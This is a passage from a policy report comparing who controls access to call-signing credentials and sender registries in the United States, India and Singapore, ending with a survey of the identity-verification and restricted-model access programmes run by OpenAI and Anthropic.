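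According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, two trade associations, INCOMPAS and CCA, warned the FCC that proprietary branded calling products could splinter the methods for showing callers' names. They asked the agency to promote a shared standard that carries the name inside the signed file. Any phone company could then pass on a verified name, so a small pharmacy would depend less on the companies that label its calls.

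## The industry board that licenses phone companies to sign calls

A phone company needs a Service Provider Code (SPC) token to get the certificates used to sign calls. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting a token and can revoke it. The board is probably the closest American precedent for a licensing body run by incumbents, because established companies decide whether their competitors may take part.

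### The board and the companies that work for it

The phone industry organised the board in 2018 under the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards organisation. The board's twelve volunteer members meet twice a month. According to *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), trade associations and similar groups fill nine seats, AT&T and Comcast hold two as founders, and Google holds one at-large seat. Five of the nine go to small carriers and to companies that compete with the established local phone companies, so the other seven members can outvote them. Consumer groups and the banks whose numbers scammers imitate have no seats.

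The board leaves the daily work to others. A company called iconectiv, the Policy Administrator, checks applications and issues the tokens. A phone company shows its token to one of eleven approved companies, known as Certification Authorities, and receives a certificate that it uses to sign calls.

A token lasts at most two weeks and a certificate at most three years, though most issuers limit certificates to a year or less. A phone company that loses its token could therefore keep signing calls with a certificate it already has. To prevent this, the administrator asks the issuer to identify the certificate and adds it to a public list of revoked ones. The issuer does not handle the calls and cannot see how its customers grade them.

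### Three conditions for a token

A new internet phone company that wants to sign calls for the pharmacy must first file Form 499-A, the revenue report that phone companies send to the government each year. It also needs an Operating Company Number, a code assigned by the National Exchange Carrier Association. It must also appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and certify there that it signs calls or has a program to prevent illegal ones.

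Honest and dishonest companies alike can meet all three conditions with ordinary paperwork. The FCC complains that the board never evaluates whether an applicant is a legitimate business. The board replies that vetting should happen earlier, and that a bad applicant must already have lied to the FCC or to the association. But the FCC accepts every filing into its database and removes bad ones only afterwards. The board was relying on the FCC's database to screen applicants while the FCC was relying on the board, so in practice neither examined them closely.

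The industry scheme also depends on access to the FCC's records. During the long federal shutdown of 2025, the administrator could not check them, so new applicants had to wait until the government reopened.

### Why the FCC stayed out at first

When the FCC ordered phone companies in 2020 to sign calls, it declined to supervise the board because it did not yet know what problems would arise. It had been asking since 2017 what role it should play, though, and it left itself room to step in later. In 2021 it created one outside check on the board by letting phone companies that lost their tokens appeal to the FCC, and it gave itself 180 days to decide each appeal.

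This restraint was reasonable while many companies didn't need a token because someone else could sign their calls. But a 2024 order required each company to sign with its own certificate by 18 September 2025. As a result, according to the board's 2025 annual report, the scheme added more than 550 phone companies that year, most of them between June and September, up from just over 100 in 2024. By August 2026 it had more than 2,200.

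If the FCC adopts its proposal to bar unsigned calls from internet-based networks, a phone company without a token could struggle to do business at all.

### Whom the board removed in 2025

The administrator revoked 99 tokens in 2025 because companies did not pay their fees, and 99 because companies did not supply the revenue data that determines the fee. Forty companies in the first group and 20 in the second regained their tokens after paying or sending the data. Seven more companies faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database filings. If no company appears in two of these groups, fees and missing data account for about 97 percent of the 205 revocations. The annual report does not mention the board revoking any token that year because a company graded calls wrongly.

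The seven came from a much longer list. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 deficient database filings. The board and the administrator compared these with the token holders and found 52 possible matches. Some of those companies had a second valid filing under an affiliate's name, and others quickly corrected their paperwork. Revoking all 52 tokens at once would have cut off companies that had done little wrong, so the board's caution seems justified.

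The industry board has also set policy on who may enter a national network. When foreign phone companies began to apply, it had to decide whether they could sign American calls. It allowed them to, provided that they used the certificates only for calls from US numbers, and it did so by amending its definition of a wrong grade.

### The dispute over enforcement

In May 2026 the FCC concluded that the board "may be too forgiving". It wrote that, despite well-known reports of wrong grades, the board had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over fees or revenue data. The FCC also knew of no certificate issuer that the board had suspended or removed, and no phone company had ever appealed a revocation to the agency.

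The board had objected to an earlier draft of this finding. ATIS's *Input to Draft FCC KYUP FNPRM* (2026), a set of slides presented on the board's behalf, said revocations had also followed FCC rulings, database removals, wrong grades and voluntary surrenders. The FCC then limited its criticism to permanent revocations the board had made on its own initiative. It acknowledged that some companies had corrected their grades before losing a token or regained one afterwards.

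The board still called the finding inaccurate. In August it described eight investigations that began with complaints from state attorneys general. Six companies fixed the problem. The board permanently revoked the token of the seventh. It suspended the eighth and then removed it permanently after the FCC took action against the company.

If this account is right, the FCC's statement was wrong about one company, but its broader criticism is better supported. ZipDX, whose data suggested that 25 companies carried most illegal calls, told the FCC that the expected revocations of problem companies' tokens had not happened. The board's eight cases also came from state officials rather than its own searches. The board says it has investigated every complaint it received, but that is a modest standard for a body that controls access to the system.

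The absence of appeals is weak evidence of the quality of the board's decisions. A company that lost its token over an unpaid bill could get it back more easily by paying than by appealing to the FCC, which could take up to 180 days. Hardly any company has lost a token over a disputed judgment.

The record on certificate issuers is also thin. FCC staff have anecdotal evidence that some issuers serve an unusually large number of companies that grade calls wrongly. This doesn't prove misconduct, since issuers cannot see the calls and a large issuer would have more bad customers. The board says it has acted against one issuer that broke its rules, but the only issuer departure it describes was voluntary. Several companies applied to become issuers in 2025, but all failed the board's review. The FCC notes that the board has published no written policy for choosing issuers, so outsiders cannot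 tell whether the review was careful or unfair.

### Why competitors make reluctant enforcers

The board gives several reasons for treating revocation as a last resort. A false accusation could ruin a small phone company, and a rival might make one for that purpose. Investigators also lose information when a company stops signing, because they can no longer read its name from the calls it sends. The board therefore prefers to correct companies that are willing to cooperate.

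Its most important reason is antitrust law. The board cites *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. The Court declined to treat every such expulsion as automatically illegal, but it left room for harsher treatment where a group controls something that competitors need. An SPC token may well fit that description. Members who vote to remove a competitor could therefore expose themselves and their employers to a lawsuit, while they face little personal risk if they let a bad company stay.

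The public record contains no clear example of incumbents using the board to exclude rivals, and the arrival of more than 550 new entrants in a year suggests that they have not. There is stronger evidence of lax enforcement. Still, the unexplained refusals of would-be certificate issuers leave some doubt about exclusion, and a board with broader powers might behave differently.

The FCC wants the board to do much more. The table compares its main proposals with the board's replies.

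| FCC proposal | Board's reply |
|---|---|
| Vet applicants and existing token holders | Opposes it, and wants the FCC to check its own database |
| Refuse companies that are unlikely to follow the rules | Opposes it, because the board would have to guess about competitors |
| Accept informal or anonymous complaints | Opposes it, because rivals could make false ones |
| Exchange information with the Industry Traceback Group | Supports it |
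| Obtain data from call analytics companies | Opposes it, because the board cannot verify the data |
| Act on evidence by a deadline, perhaps 10 business days | Opposes a fixed deadline |
| Report to the FCC every quarter | Accepts it if the reports are limited to useful information |
| Allow more appeals to the FCC | Accepts appeals by removed issuers, but not appeals against a decision to take no action |

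The FCC also asked whether the board should suspend a token immediately when it sees evidence of flagrant abuse. A related proposal would require phone companies to tell the FCC and the board when they reasonably believe that another company is sending illegal calls, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Because competitors would be reporting one another, the board's worry about false accusations is harder to dismiss.

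The board's position on speed is less consistent. Its annual report gives the industry's ability to react quickly as one reason for having an industry scheme. Yet in August it told the FCC that a volunteer board could not promise an answer in ten business days, and that six months was too short to adopt the new rules. It had taken thirteen months to select its administrator and then build and test the system. The board does act promptly when the FCC makes the decision. Once the agency removes a company from its database, the administrator revokes the company's token in about ten business days.

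The two sides also disagree about whether the FCC has legal power over the board. The agency relies on the TRACED Act, its authority over phone numbers and the law against deceptive caller ID. The board answers that these laws cover phone companies and spoofers, and that it neither carries calls nor assigns numbers. It also argues that it has no legal existence apart from ATIS. But FCC rules require phone companies to use the industry's signing standards, so the agency could probably achieve much of what it wants by putting conditions on those companies.

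The board would prefer the FCC to start with its own database. The FCC issued proposals to strengthen that database in July 2026. The board supports turning registration into a genuine application. It also asks for protection from liability if it must take on more enforcement, although it doubts that the FCC can fully shield the board's members from antitrust claims. A public agency that made the decisions itself would not need this protection.

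### What a token costs

Each company's yearly fee depends on its revenue. STI-GA's *Policy Decision 005* (2025) sets the 2026 fee at 0.00002705 times the larger of the totals on lines 423 and 514 in column A of Form 499-A, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500.

Line 423 is also used to calculate payments into the Universal Service Fund, a federal programme that subsidises phone and internet service. USAC's *2025 FCC Form 499-A/Q True Up*, a guide from the company that administers the fund, uses only the columns for interstate and international revenue, while Column A also includes revenue from calls within a state. Contributions are generally based on sales to end users, so a wholesaler that carries huge numbers of calls for other phone companies may owe a small fee.

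The minimum fee applies to companies with less than about $16.6 million in counted revenue ($450 ÷ the factor of 0.00002705), and the maximum to those with more than about $3.6 billion ($97,500 ÷ 0.00002705). Companies in between all pay the same share of their counted revenue.

| Counted revenue | 2026 fee | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $450 | 0.45% |
| $1 million | $450 | 0.045% |
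| $10 million | $450 | 0.0045% |
| $100 million | $2,705 | 0.0027% |
| $30 billion | $97,500 | 0.0003% |

As a share of revenue, a company with $1 million in revenue pays nearly 17 times as much as one with $100 million, and about 140 times as much as one with $30 billion. The fee is steeply regressive, but $450 is too little to deter most serious businesses or a robocaller.

Small companies used to pay more. TransNexus' *Service provider STI fee changes for 2021* gives a minimum of $825 and a factor of 0.0001821 for that year. A company with $10 million in revenue would have paid $1,821 in 2021, four times its fee in 2026. The maximum has fallen too, from $283,950. The board says it aims only to cover its costs, and many more companies now share them.

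The board charges the fee for a full calendar year, even to a company that registers in December. Other costs may matter more. Mondaq's *FCC's Looming STIR/SHAKEN Requirements May Raise USF Obligations* warns that companies filing Form 499-A for the first time may face new scrutiny of what they owe to the Universal Service Fund. A small reseller that should have been contributing for years could owe far more than the price of a token.

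### The Industry Traceback Group

The board handles credentials, while a separate industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, traces suspicious calls. The group is run by USTelecom, a trade association that also appoints one of the board's members. The TRACED Act requires the FCC to register a single private consortium to trace these calls, and the FCC has chosen USTelecom's group every time since 2020.

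The group traces a suspicious call back from the carrier that delivered it to the company whose customer made the call, or to the gateway company. Mondaq's *Federal Communications Commission Enforcement Advisory Targets MVNO Robocall Compliance Obligations* reports that companies must answer within 24 hours, including those that only resell another carrier's service. The group also records the signing information at each step, which can reveal companies that repeatedly give wrong grades.

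A company that ignores these requests can lose access to the American phone network as well as its token. In August 2026 the FCC (2026) ordered a group of companies that had failed to answer several tracebacks to correct their database filings or explain why the agency should not remove them from the database. Other phone companies are not allowed to accept calls from a company that has been removed. The following week the FCC cut off 14 companies for breaking its robocall rules (Johnson, 2026). The industry group supplies evidence in such cases, but the FCC, a public agency, decides whether to remove a company.

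The FTC relied on traced calls when it warned gateway companies, and nearly all the matching robocall campaigns stopped after the warnings. In its application to keep the job, USTelecom also says the group has worked with mobile carriers to disrupt fraud involving SIM boxes, according to Communications Daily's *USTelecom Group Asks to Remain Registered Robocall Traceback Consortium* (2025). Congress requires the FCC to report on tracebacks every year, so the group faces more regular public scrutiny than the Governance Authority does.

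Competition for the role has been weak. ZipDX, the small company that runs the RRAPTOR honeypot, applied in 2022. It withdrew after agreeing to supply the group with robocall data, according to tlp.law. TransNexus' *ITG reappointed Registered Traceback Consortium* reports that iconectiv, which already administered the signing system, applied the next year and lost. Nobody else applied in 2025, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025).

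The FCC had grounds for keeping the incumbent, which had experience and wide support among commenters. But each renewal adds to that experience and makes it harder for a newcomer to win. Small phone companies must answer a body run by a trade association that also represents larger competitors, and the 24-hour deadline is harder to meet for a reseller with a handful of staff than for AT&T. If the Governance Authority begins to act on the group's information, as both it and the FCC want, a small company could lose its right to sign calls because of evidence that one industry body gathered and another judged. The company could appeal to the FCC, but it might have to operate without a token while it waited.

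## Sender registries in India and Singapore

In the American schemes for texts and calls, industry bodies write most of the rules and judge most of the cases. Governments hold more of that control in India and Singapore. India's regulator makes the rules and the carriers run the registries, while a public body runs Singapore's registry.

India and Singapore both let organisations send texts under a name, so a bank's message can arrive from "MYBANK" instead of a phone number. This helps customers recognise the bank but also gives fraudsters a name to imitate. Much of the two registries' work is controlling who may use which name.

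### How Indian carriers check each text

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) made the current rules in July 2018, and all of them were in force by the end of February 2019. Under TRAI's *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations, 2018* (2018), a business must register with a carrier before it sends commercial texts. Guidelines from TRAI (2024) apply this to businesses of any size, so a hair salon that texts appointment reminders would have to register.

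The salon can choose its carrier. It first proves its identity with documents such as a tax certificate, then obtains a header, the name of up to eleven characters that customers will see. A letter after the name shows the kind of message, such as P for a promotion or T for a transaction. Last, the salon registers a template for each kind of text it sends, made up of fixed words and blanks. A reminder might have blanks for the customer's name, the date and the time. The salon must also submit in advance any web link or callback number it wants to include.

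When the salon sends a reminder, it attaches codes that identify the salon, the header and the template. Software compares the text with the template, a step TRAI calls scrubbing, and rejects the text if the two do not match. For promotions, it also checks whether the recipient has blocked such messages. Subscribers can block all promotions, or only those on certain subjects or at certain hours. About 224 million of India's 1.35 billion subscribers had registered a preference by September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Trai sees drop in spam calls on network* (2026).

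The carriers keep these records on a distributed ledger, a shared database in which several companies hold copies and nobody can alter an entry later. By August 2024 the ledger covered about 280,000 senders and 6 million templates, or about 21 templates per sender, according to TRAI's *Consultation Paper on Review of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations* (2024). Carriers have to review each template. American carriers ask for sample messages at registration and use spam filters to check later texts.

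### The launch in March 2021

Carriers started checking texts against templates only two years after the rules took effect. In February 2021 the Delhi High Court ordered TRAI to enforce its rules strictly, and the carriers began the checks on 8 March. Bank customers stopped receiving the one-time passwords they needed to approve payments, and online rail bookings failed. Free Press Journal reported that, by some estimates, 40 percent of one-time password texts failed or arrived late.

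TRAI suspended the check the next day. In its *Press release on the temporary suspension of implementation of Content template Scrubbing* (2021), it blamed senders that had not met the requirements and gave them seven days to register their templates. Three days later, in its *Press release on implementation of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations* (2021), it threatened to publish the names of senders that still did not comply.

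On 17 March the carriers switched the check back on but let failing texts through, so that TRAI could see who was failing without harming customers. Six days later TRAI reported that all the major banks and big bulk-texting companies still fell short. On 26 March TRAI named 40 senders and 40 texting companies. The senders included State Bank of India, the National Stock Exchange and the Rajasthan State Health Society. One of the texting companies was the Indian arm of Kaleyra, TCR's parent company. Some senders had no registered template, and others sent texts that differed from the one they had registered. Several large banks had registered their templates but left out the codes.

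The carriers resumed blocking on 1 April, and TRAI announced that they had seen no major problems.

TRAI attributed the failures to a "lack of due care and diligence" by senders and texting companies. That is partly fair, because they had two years' notice and most of them complied within about three weeks of the outage. But all of India's major banks failed the check, so TRAI probably shares the blame. It could have run the check before the launch without blocking any texts, and found the same faults before any passwords went undelivered.

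The outage was a clear case of false blocking. The banks were who they claimed to be, and their customers had requested the passwords. The software rejected many of the password texts because they lacked a code, which had nothing to do with whether they were harmful.

Still, TRAI noticed the problem and ordered every carrier to stop within a day. It also published its reasons and named the senders at fault.

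### What registration costs an Indian sender

India's carriers decide what to charge for registering senders, headers and templates, and they may demand a security deposit. TRAI can set the fees itself, but the regulations contain no standard price. So the companies that run the registry control part of the cost of entry, even though a public regulator wrote the rules.

India's telecom regulator, TRAI, limits what the recipient's carrier may charge the sender's carrier for delivering a commercial text. The limit is 5 paise, or about 0.06 US cents. The big American carriers' surcharges average about seven times as much. Government messages are exempt from the charge on service texts.

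TRAI amended the rules in 2025, and most of the burden on small senders now comes from paperwork, which a bank can give to its compliance staff. Carriers must physically verify each sender, take biometric details such as a fingerprint from the person who acts for it, and link the sender to a unique mobile number. Every year the sender must certify that its details, headers and templates are still correct, or the carrier suspends them automatically. Carriers also deactivate any header or template that nobody has used for 90 days, so a shop that advertises only before Diwali would have to ask for its template back every year.

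Foreign senders face a further obstacle, because carriers may not deliver texts from abroad that show a name.

Carriers also have wide discretion. Under the codes of practice they wrote to implement TRAI's rules, the company that registers headers has sole discretion to refuse one, and a carrier can reject a template because of a keyword. A sender can appeal to TRAI if a carrier suspends or disconnects it over spam complaints. It must first give the carrier seven business days to reconsider, and it must complain to TRAI within 60 days of the original action. TRAI can order the carrier to restore the service. A sender cannot use this appeal if it is refused registration of a header or template, and has only the carrier's own grievance process.

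### Complaints about registered and unregistered senders

TRAI counts complaints about registered senders separately from complaints about unregistered ones. Nobody publishes that split for American texts, which is a large part of why there is so little American evidence on displacement.

| | Registered senders | Unregistered senders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2020 | 349,111 | 307,043 | 656,154 |
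| 2021 | 428,290 | 855,771 | 1,284,061 |
| 2022 | 178,690 | 904,359 | 1,083,049 |
| 2023 | 139,886 | 1,222,946 | 1,362,832 |

Between 2021 and 2023, complaints about registered senders fell by 67 percent, complaints about unregistered senders rose by 43 percent, and total complaints rose by 6 percent. TRAI concluded that its rules had substantially controlled registered senders, but that many businesses had begun making promotional calls from ordinary ten-digit numbers to bypass the ledger.

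This is better evidence of displacement than anything available for the United States, but the figures combine texts and calls. TRAI describes the unregistered problem mainly as one of calls, which can't be checked against a template as texts can, and unwanted calls might have increased anyway. Under the current rules, subscribers can complain about a registered sender only if they have registered their preferences, and about five in six have not. Anyone can complain about an unregistered sender, so the count understates how much spam comes through the registered route.

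The timing is only weak evidence of displacement. Monthly complaints about unregistered senders roughly doubled between 2020 and 2021, but yearly totals cannot show whether the increase came before or after the check began in April 2021.

Complaints have since grown much faster. There were 3.11 million in 2025 and 2.08 million in the first half of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt. Mulls Empowering Trai To Penalise Telecom Operators On Pesky Calls, SMSes* (2026). Another 1.53 million followed between July and September, bringing the nine-month total to 3.61 million, more than in all of 2025.

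Some of this growth probably reflects easier reporting. ProKerala's *Govt takes action against over 1.24 lakh telecom resources in Q3* (2026) reports that 93 percent of complaints in the latest quarter came through TRAI's app. In the same quarter, complaints rose by 41 percent while the number of calls that the carriers' AI software flagged as suspected spam fell by about a fifth, so either people were complaining more readily or the software was missing more spam.

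### Why carriers were slow to punish their customers

In its 2024 consultation paper, TRAI found that carriers had handed out many headers and templates without much scrutiny. When a carrier blacklisted a header, the sender could get a new one from the same carrier or a rival. Carriers were reluctant to punish the senders, who were their own customers, because of a "fear of losing out the business".

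Because Indian carriers compete as registrars, an honest business that one refuses can apply to another, whereas a sender that TCR rejects has no other registry to try. But spammers can switch carriers too, and each carrier knows that a strict policy will send paying customers to its rivals. Since the amendments, once one carrier has suspended or blacklisted a sender, the others must stop its traffic within 24 hours and may not register it again while the penalty lasts. This stops penalized senders from switching carriers, but it also means that one carrier's mistaken penalty applies nationwide.

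The amended rules are much harsher on unregistered senders. Previously, these senders received a warning for the first violation and a limit of 20 calls and 20 texts a day for the second, and lost their numbers only after the third. Now the carrier suspends all of a sender's outgoing service once five people have complained within ten days, then investigates. If it confirms the violation, every carrier bars the sender's outgoing service for 15 days. After a second violation, the sender is disconnected for a year. The same complaint threshold applies to registered businesses that make promotional calls from numbers reserved for service calls.

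Five complaints is a low threshold for a business that phones thousands of people, and a determined rival could organise that many. The American board that controls call-signing credentials cites this risk as a reason for moving slowly. TRAI accepted the risk and gave accused senders a right to respond and to appeal.

Carriers also face a penalty of 5,000 rupees (about $56) for each failure to act against an unregistered sender and for each header or template they register improperly, up to a total of 5 million rupees (about $56,000) a month in each service area. TRAI's 2024 draft had proposed 10,000 rupees for failing to act against an individual and 100,000 for failing to act against a company.

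TRAI may also struggle to collect penalties, because it has to ask the telecoms department to deduct them from the carrier. In November 2026 the government was working on a provision to resolve doubts about the regulator's power to penalise carriers, according to Business Standard's *Govt working on provision for Trai's penal power on spam rule violations* (2026).

Enforcement has nevertheless increased. Between April and June 2026, carriers barred 137,000 numbers and other lines for 15 days and blocked 2,873 headers, according to ANI's *TRAI Acts Against 1.83 Lakh Resources for Spam Control* (2026). From July to September, Airtel disconnected 7,889 lines for repeat violations, Jio 4,963, Vi 355 and the government-owned BSNL none. BSNL may carry less spam than its rivals, but this gives no reason to think that public ownership makes a carrier stricter.

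TRAI has since ordered carriers to act against senders that their AI software flags, even if nobody has complained, as Kumar reported in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*. The software flagged 18.28 billion calls between July and September, about 2.6 percent of all calls and about 12,000 for every complaint. If it was wrong about 1 percent of them, it mislabelled about 183 million legitimate calls. Carriers must verify a flagged sender's details before they disconnect it, which should catch some of these mistakes.

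### Singapore's voluntary registry

Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot registry of sender names in August 2021. Text scams then surged, and IMDA brought forward the full registry, the SMS Sender ID Registry, to March 2022. An organisation that joined could reserve its names, and carriers blocked texts from anyone else who used them. Joining was voluntary, and more than 120 organisations had joined by August 2022, according to IMDA (2022).

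Reported text scams fell by 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to Mobile World Live. The registry could have had a large effect even with so few members, because scammers prefer to imitate a few well-known names, such as banks.

But the 64 percent fall was probably measured from a peak. Commsrisk reports that texts accounted for about 8 percent of scam reports in the second quarter of 2022, compared with 10 percent in 2021. If the total number of scam reports was the same in the last quarter of 2021, texts would have made up about 22 percent of them, more than twice that year's average. Some of the fall would therefore probably have happened without a registry. Carriers also began scanning texts for scams inside their networks in 2022, which makes the registry's effect harder to isolate.

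### The "Likely-SCAM" label

From 31 January 2023, organisations in Singapore that text under a name had to register it. Texts from unregistered names then arrived under the heading "Likely-SCAM", as IMDA had warned a week earlier in *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). IMDA planned to use the label for about six months and then block unregistered names, according to Global Compliance News (2022), but it seems to have kept the label for longer. An IMDA account with figures up to December 2023 still describes unregistered names as labelled, as does the agency's standing page, *Anti Scam Measures*, which compares the label to a spam folder.

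Wrongly labeling a text does less damage than wrongly blocking it, because the recipient still gets the text. But every unregistered sender gets the same label, whether it is a clinic or a scammer.

Legitimate organisations almost certainly received the label. According to Mothership (2023), more than 1,200 had registered by late January 2023, the week before the deadline, and nearly 4,000 had by December. So about 70 percent of the December total joined after the January count. Some were probably new to texting or signed up in the last few days before the deadline, but any that texted under an unregistered name after it would have appeared as likely scammers. IMDA advised people who were unsure about a labelled text to check with family and friends. It would be useful to know how many genuine messages about appointments and bills people ignored because of the label.

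The main barrier for foreign organisations is that every sender must have a Singaporean entity number, which a foreign company gets by registering with the country's company registrar. Senders must also send their texts through an aggregator that IMDA has licensed.

### Whether Singapore's scammers moved elsewhere

IMDA reports that text scams fell by 70 percent in the three months after registration became compulsory. It gives no case numbers and the period is short, but a fall is plausible because the registry and label make it hard to pose as a known organisation. The label also warns recipients about any other sender using an unregistered name.

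The effect on fraud as a whole must have been small. If texts were still about 8 percent of scam reports, a 70 percent fall would have reduced the total by less than 6 percent. The first recorded fall in total scam cases came in 2025, when they dropped by 27.6 percent, from 51,501 to 37,308, according to police figures in The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Losses fell by 17.9 percent to S$913.1 million. The drop in cases came two years after registration became compulsory, so other measures probably caused most of it.

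The registry does not cover WhatsApp, Telegram or other messaging apps, and scammers who lost the use of texts could easily have moved to them. These totals do not show whether they did. However, text scams made up too small a share of the total for such a move to explain why fraud remained so high. Cases of scammers posing as government officials rose by 123.6 percent in 2025, and scammers can do this by phone or app without a registered name.

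Since December 2022, Singapore's carriers have also blocked calls from abroad that falsely show a Singaporean number. Calls from abroad showing Singaporean numbers fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Carriers judged 12 million of those to be fake and blocked them. The method is simpler than American call signing because the carrier checks whether a call from abroad shows a local number and does not have to trust another company's grade.

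### Who controls each registry

| | India | Singapore | United States (10DLC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | TRAI sets the duties, and carriers write the detailed codes | IMDA | Carriers, with TCR designing the forms |
| Who decides cases | Carriers | The public registry | TCR, vetting firms, texting companies and carriers |
| Who pays | Senders, mostly at prices carriers set | Senders | Senders |
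| Who hears appeals | The carrier, then TRAI for penalties over complaints | A public body, subject to review by the courts | The companies that made the decision |

Indian carriers still make the everyday decisions and have the same commercial reasons as American carriers to favour large customers, but TRAI can inspect their databases in real time, order them to change their codes and overrule some of their penalties. Carriers must also publish a list of headers and their owners, and a monthly summary of complaints. If American carriers had to publish as much, outsiders could answer many of the questions about 10DLC.

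Public control has its own bias, since a government that writes the rules can exempt itself. Indian subscribers cannot block government messages, and the government does not need their consent to send them. TRAI also forbids call-blocking apps to label or block the number ranges reserved for registered businesses, though users may still manage their own preferences. This rule protects pharmacies and banks from a mistaken "spam" label, much like the ban on labelling A-grade calls that the FCC has considered. It also prevents apps from blocking every sales call from those ranges, even for users who want that.

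### What differs from the United States

The most important difference is that texts show the sender's registered name, whereas the recipient of an American business text usually sees only ten digits. A bank's customers benefit directly from the registry because impostors cannot easily use the bank's name. Faklaris (2024), in *Mitigating Smishing*, suggests that the United States could adopt a naming scheme for short codes like India's, which might be simpler than filtering every route a text can take. She cites a study in which 76.5 percent of participants judged genuine texts to be fake, so honest senders also have something to gain.

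The number of senders matters too. Singapore's officials had about 4,000 organisations to register by the end of 2023, few enough to check closely. India had 70 times as many, and TRAI found that carriers were approving senders' headers and templates with little care. The United States has millions of businesses that might want to text customers, so a register of all their names would be closer in scale to India's. Australia made its register of sender names compulsory in 2026, and its complaint figures will offer another comparison once they cover a full year.

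The regulators in India and Singapore also have authority over texting that the FCC gave up in 2018. India's regulator, TRAI, used that authority to halt a faulty check nationwide in a day.

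## The access checks that AI developers already run

OpenAI and Anthropic screen their own customers, and no regulator keeps a register of AI users like the registers of text senders in India and Singapore. The companies may ask an ordinary customer for proof of identity, and they vet security professionals and some scientists before giving them capabilities that other users don't get. Each company writes its own rules, decides each case and hears any appeal.

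The table shows how the main checks worked in late 2026.

| Scheme | What prompts a check | What approval unlocks | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Trying to use certain models, features or programmes | Those products, if the account also meets any other conditions | Retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers it |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Applying for it | Fewer refusals on security work, and specialised models for some organisations | Retry only where OpenAI offers it |
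| Anthropic identity verification | Trying to use certain capabilities, or a routine or safety check | Use of the capability that prompted the check | Several attempts, then a help form, and an appeal form for banned accounts |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Applying for it | Fewer blocks on security work, at three levels | Reapply after seven days |

### OpenAI's checks

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, an identity check for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models. A developer had to show government ID from a country where OpenAI offers API access. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations did not qualify, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, thought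 OpenAI wanted to keep out developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to one organisation.

The rules have since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and there is no mention of being able to verify another after 90 days. A consultant who sets up accounts for two clients can verify only one of them. OpenAI may also ask a business for its legal name, address, tax number and official documents, which it can check against public records and screen for legal and other risks.

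Most of the grounds for refusal OpenAI lists concern paperwork, such as an expired ID or a name that doesn't match the records. A much broader one is that an organisation "does not meet current eligibility requirements". OpenAI does not explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot override them. A refused customer keeps the access it already had.

OpenAI has a separate programme for cybersecurity, because a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help a criminal exploit them. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, which is a physical device that proves they own the account. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18 and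 does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on some general models, but OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Early participants included the security company Zscaler and U.S. Bank. OpenAI also gave an earlier cyber model to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems.

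### Anthropic's checks and restricted models

Anthropic asks some users for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI has used Persona too, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Organization could not be verified*. Someone whose documents Persona's software can't read may therefore have the same trouble with both developers, although each sets its own rules.

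Anthropic says that a check may follow an attempt to use "certain capabilities" or form part of routine safety work. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that the company had not said which uses it meant. An earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* listed four grounds for banning an account, including use by a minor and opening an account from an unsupported country. The current version gives only repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms as examples, so a banned user now has less information about the possible reason. But Anthropic's staff can look at Persona's records when they review an appeal, so a wrongly rejected person has a better chance there than at OpenAI, which has a rule against overrides.

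Anthropic also withholds its strongest models from the general public. In April 2026 it gave about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos under Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's reason for limiting access, given in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, was that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model for cyberattacks.

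Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Only vetted organisations and researchers can use Claude Mythos 5.2, through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work.

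| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
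| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can still use the ordinary models and any lower tier for which it qualifies.

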